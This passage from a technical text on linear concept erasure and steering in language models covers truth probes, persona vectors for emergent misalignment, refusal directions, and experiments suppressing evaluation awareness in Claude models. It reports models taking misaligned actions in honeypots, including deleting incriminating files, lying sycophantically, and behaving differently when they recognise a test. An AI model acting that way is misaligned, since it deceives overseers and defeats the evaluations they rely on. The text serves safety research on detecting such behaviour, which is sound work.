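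The last row of the table shows that an edit can change a model's verdict on truth without following a direction specific to truth, which limits what such experiments can establish. Marks and Tegmark fitted the directions in that row on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, so the labels had nothing to do with truth. In the 13B model, the resulting mean difference still changed verdicts more than any logistic-regression direction fitted on true and false statements. This may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the translation statements (r = 0.95).

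These experiments also added and subtracted directions without erasing any. They show that later layers respond to δ, but the model may be able to use other directions when δ is erased.

### How far a truth direction carries

The direction that separates true from false can differ between kinds of statement. In the 13B model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, and in one of the middle layers the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were almost at right angles. In the 70B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements shared a direction.

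Suppose that two datasets of the same size have mean differences t + a and t − a, of equal length. Here t is what they share and a is what reverses. For cities and their negations, a might be how closely the model associates two words. "Paris" and "France" go together in a true plain statement and in a false negated one. Pooling the datasets gives the mean difference t. Mean projection deletes t and leaves a gap of a in one dataset and −a in the other:

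- If the original differences were at right angles, t and a are equally long, and 71% of the gap remains in each dataset.
- If they pointed in opposite directions, t is zero. The pooled activations then guard truth linearly before any edit, although a separate probe for each dataset may read it perfectly.

Whether the leftover a is a failure depends on the purpose of the erasure. Leaving word association in place may be acceptable if the goal was to remove the model's representation of truth, but the erasure has failed if the goal was to stop a reader from telling true statements from false ones.

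More capable models seem to have a larger shared part. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. By a low bar, an AUROC above 0.5, the probes succeeded on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, it made almost no difference whether the probe was a mean-difference probe, a support vector machine, logistic regression or a small neural network. A more demanding control compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had random weights. On unseen statements about animals, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with trained ones, so the structure comes from training. The abstract reports that probes trained on plain statements carried over to question answering.

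Lies told to please someone are a harder case. Ying and colleagues tested five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama-3.3-70B, using logistic regression for the final experiments. Probes trained on one type transferred well to the others. They failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, so a shared direction exists even though training on a single domain doesn't find it.

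Chat training may have made the model represent sycophancy less like the other types. Probes trained on factual and similar truths detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues found that one number predicts almost perfectly how well a probe w_A from one domain works in another, with R² = 0.98. It is the cosine between the two probes after weighting by the covariance Σ of the test data:

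w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

The ordinary cosine reached only 0.56. The paper leaves the difference unexplained, but there is a simple explanation for discriminant probes. If w_B = Σ⁻¹δ_B, the numerator of the covariance-weighted cosine is w_A·δ_B, the gap between domain B's class means along A's probe. Apart from a factor that depends only on B, the weighted cosine is this gap divided by the standard deviation of the probe's scores, and that separation largely determines the AUROC.

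The formula also shows why transfer poorly predicts erasure. A probe transfers when w_A·δ_B is large, but mean projection fitted on domain A erases truth in domain B only when the mean differences δ_A and δ_B are parallel, which is a much stricter condition. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, probes transferred well between types of truth before any edit, but after LEACE erased one type, new probes for the other types still classified their own domains perfectly.

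A direction can also decode truth in every domain and still fail to steer the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues measured how steering changed the log-probability advantage of right over wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. But these were classifier directions from a version of INLP. Classifier directions did much worse than the mean difference in Llama-2-13B, so a mean difference taken over all the domains might have steered better.

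### Misalignment and character traits

Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence that an edit close to the mean difference can control a safety-relevant behaviour. Deleting the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning eliminated misaligned answers. He also did the opposite, adding the subspace to a Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model that had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers rose with the dose, from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any dose.

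The subspace partly overlapped a direction associated with the model's assistant persona, so the deletion might have worked by disturbing ordinary assistant behaviour. Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, and the model again gave no misaligned answers. Style also seems an unlikely explanation, since about 82% of the subspace lay outside a subspace built from differences in style.

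The result was much weaker on a frozen model. Deleting the subspace during text generation removed only about a third of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), while deleting a random subspace removed roughly none. A developer who finds the direction in a finished model and removes it will therefore probably still see most of the behaviour.

How researchers build the contrast affects what the direction contains. Nadaf compared the same response after two different instructions, so the response's wording could not differ. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses to the same prompts. It averages each response's activations over its tokens, then averages the differences across pairs. Because the paired responses contain different words, the paper warns that the direction may also encode content or style, and uses it to trace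 the model's computation, not to measure misalignment. Deleting such a direction could remove a tone along with the harmful disposition.

The mean difference is now a standard tool for character traits, where it is called a *persona vector*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the mean of activations with the trait minus the mean of activations without it. Software can collect both groups of activations automatically from a written description of the trait. Adding a negative multiple of the vector to a model's activations suppresses the trait, but the trait can still be read from the activations as easily as before.

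Such a shift can move some traits more than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applied persona vectors to open-weight models, sorts traits into those a model shows naturally, those that steering can move, and those that resist steering. Pairs of traits interfered destructively only when steering could move both, so suppressing one such trait may disturb another. For some traits, the usual procedure found no working direction in a model, but a vector from a related fine-tuned version worked. Failing to find a mean-difference direction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the trait.

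### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a safety test because something in the prompt marks it as a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, without implying consciousness. If a developer could remove it, the test would better predict how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The AI company Anthropic has tried this with its own models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment that suppressed two kinds of direction. Some were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI talking with a user. Others were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate directions. The tests included honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave unnoticed. The table shows how often the model took misaligned actions.

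| Test | Voiced awareness before the edit | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Claude Sonnet 4, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, perturbing the model along ten random features of the same size caused no misaligned actions and reduced voiced awareness less, so general damage is a less likely explanation. However, 8–9% was the highest rate among the many directions tested, and most gave 1–5% or nothing. An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive and in some cases misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

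Anthropic discusses two other explanations for the result. The first is that the directions may mix evaluation awareness with good behaviour, so suppressing them would make the model less ethical for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. The second is that the edit may have degraded the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic describes this lack of discussion as unusual for misbehaviour in such scenarios.

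Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a later experiment with better-matched controls. It suppressed three directions related to evaluation: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The control directions also came from contrasting sentences, but about neutral subjects such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing the evaluation directions made the model voice awareness of being tested less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Cooperation with human misuse increased most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The edited model still misbehaved less than the unedited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic suppressed the directions about as strongly as it could while keeping garbled output negligible, and ran the tests on an early version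 of the model.

These experiments shift activations by a fixed vector, so they don't make evaluation and deployment prompts indistinguishable. In an audit, though, every prompt is an evaluation, and subtracting exactly δ would move the average evaluation activation to the deployment mean. But for Mythos Preview, Anthropic scaled the edit to the typical length of an activation rather than the length of δ, so it may have undershot or overshot that mean.

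How often a model says it is being tested is also a poor measure of how much evaluation awareness remains after erasure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a network that translates activations into short English explanations. In one long simulated conversation with a dependent user, the explanations described the exchange as a graded exercise, although neither the user nor the model had mentioned grading. The card also lists cases in which the explanations indicated that the model thought the environment was fake, and the model still took an unauthorised action. So a model that is aware of being evaluated doesn't always behave better, and removing that awareness won't necessarily make it behave worse.

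Studies of open-weight models have found equally mixed effects. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered models along the weights of a trained probe. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects on safety differed between models in both size and direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activations may distinguish tests from ordinary use even though the model rarely says so. Steering also had a much smaller range in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 models than in the 7-billion ones, and the strongest peak among the larger models was below the weakest among the smaller ones.

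*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that what the direction picks up may also change with scale, from the format of a test to its context. A direction fitted on multiple-choice questions could then miss a realistic scenario that a larger model recognises by its content. The paper checks its directions on a separate dataset and plots how far the AUROC is from 0.5, whether above or below. This measure suits erasure because projecting out δ is the same edit as projecting out −δ. The sign matters for steering, though, and a direction with an AUROC of 0.3 would push the model the wrong way.

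### Refusal

A single direction can also carry much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links this to the training data. In an OLMo 2 model with about a billion parameters, training on refusals that nearly all began with the same words concentrated the behaviour in a few directions. More varied openings were associated with a more spread-out representation that was harder to disable. This is evidence from only one small model, but it suggests that the number of directions a behaviour occupies depends partly on training, and that developers can change it.

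A change in how often a model refuses does not measure what it knows, because a model can refuse a question whether or not it is able to answer.

### What a successful edit proves

There is a good argument for trusting behaviour over probes. Suppose that deleting δ stops a behaviour, adding δ produces it, and control edits do neither. A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept from the edited activations. But if later layers had been using that nonlinear trace to produce the behaviour, the behaviour would have continued. On the tested inputs, then, the model used the linear part rather than the nonlinear trace. Nadaf's experiments come closest to this pattern, but his complete success came from deleting the subspace during training, when the model could still adapt, rather than from a finished model.

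This argument is sound for the behaviour that someone measured. It doesn't establish that the concept has gone, for several reasons:

- The direction may stand for something else. The direction fitted on likely and unlikely text changed verdicts about truth, and a direction for evaluation awareness may include some of the model's ethics.
- A random control may be too gentle, as Nadaf's may have been. Deleting any heavily used subspace might have had a large effect.
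- The behaviour may appear on other inputs. Nadaf found no misaligned answers to 83 questions. If those were a random sample, the behaviour could still occur on up to 3.5% of such questions, at 95% confidence.
- The concept may be ready to return, as it was after Nadaf's weight edit. In a separate test, a prompt that made the bad behaviour seem expected also revived the edited model's preference for misaligned answers.

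A linear probe at chance is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, because it only shows what the edit removed, not whether the model uses the concept. An unchanged output is also hard to interpret, because later layers may compensate for the deletion or get the same information from another token.

The outputs of a frozen model should therefore carry more weight than any probe result, provided that the controls are good. Neither outputs nor probes are enough when a capability must stay out of reach, because only determined attempts to recover it are informative in that case.

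### A worked judgement: does a model behave well only in tests?

Suppose a developer's model never misbehaves in 100 honeypots, and the developer wants to know whether it would misbehave if nothing marked them as tests. The developer plans to project out the mean difference between evaluation and deployment prompts and run the honeypots again.

The adversary here is the model's own later layers. Because they are nonlinear and can use information from every token, linear guardedness at one layer is too weak a standard. The developer doesn't need the erasure to resist fine-tuning, since nobody will retrain these layers. The developer wants to change what a frozen model does, so the evidence has to come mainly from the model's behavior.

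The test would go as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that describe the same task, with and without signs of a test. Vary both format and context, and keep some kinds of sign out of the fitting data.
2. Fit δ at each token position and layer, working from the first layer to the last with the earlier edits switched on. Hold the component along δ at the deployment mean, because the overall mean would leave the model halfway between the two conditions.
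3. Train new linear, kernel and multilayer probes on the edited activations, and score them on the kinds of sign that the eraser has not met.
4. Run the honeypots unedited, with the edit, and with control edits along neutral contrasts that remove as much variance. Check ordinary tasks for damage.
5. Apply the edit to a model with a known habit. Among the earlier work that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews is a model that other researchers trained to write type hints in its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering that model towards deployment reduced the habit. If the edit works, the hints should disappear.

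The habit in the last step can reveal recognition that the model doesn't mention. Without such a check, a null result on the honeypots could mean that the edit had failed.

| Result | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Type hints disappear, nonlinear probes are at chance, behaviour is unchanged | Good evidence that the model's conduct on these tasks doesn't depend on recognising a test |
| Misbehaviour rises with the edit but not with the controls | Evaluation awareness, or something mixed with it, was contributing |
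| Misbehaviour also rises on deployment prompts | The direction probably carries ethical content as well |
| Nonlinear probes succeed, behaviour is unchanged | Inconclusive, since the later layers may still recognise the test |
| Type hints remain | The edit has failed, whatever the linear probe says |

The number of honeypots limits how low a rate of misbehaviour the test can rule out. If the true rate were 3%, a set of 100 honeypots would show no misbehaviour about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 honeypots, and a model in wide use may have far more opportunities to misbehave than that.

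By this standard, the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support the second judgement in the table. Recognising the test, or something mixed with it, accounts for some of the model's good behaviour on honeypots. The 8–9% figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real, because the result varied with the direction chosen, and a model that has stopped mentioning a test may still be responding to it.
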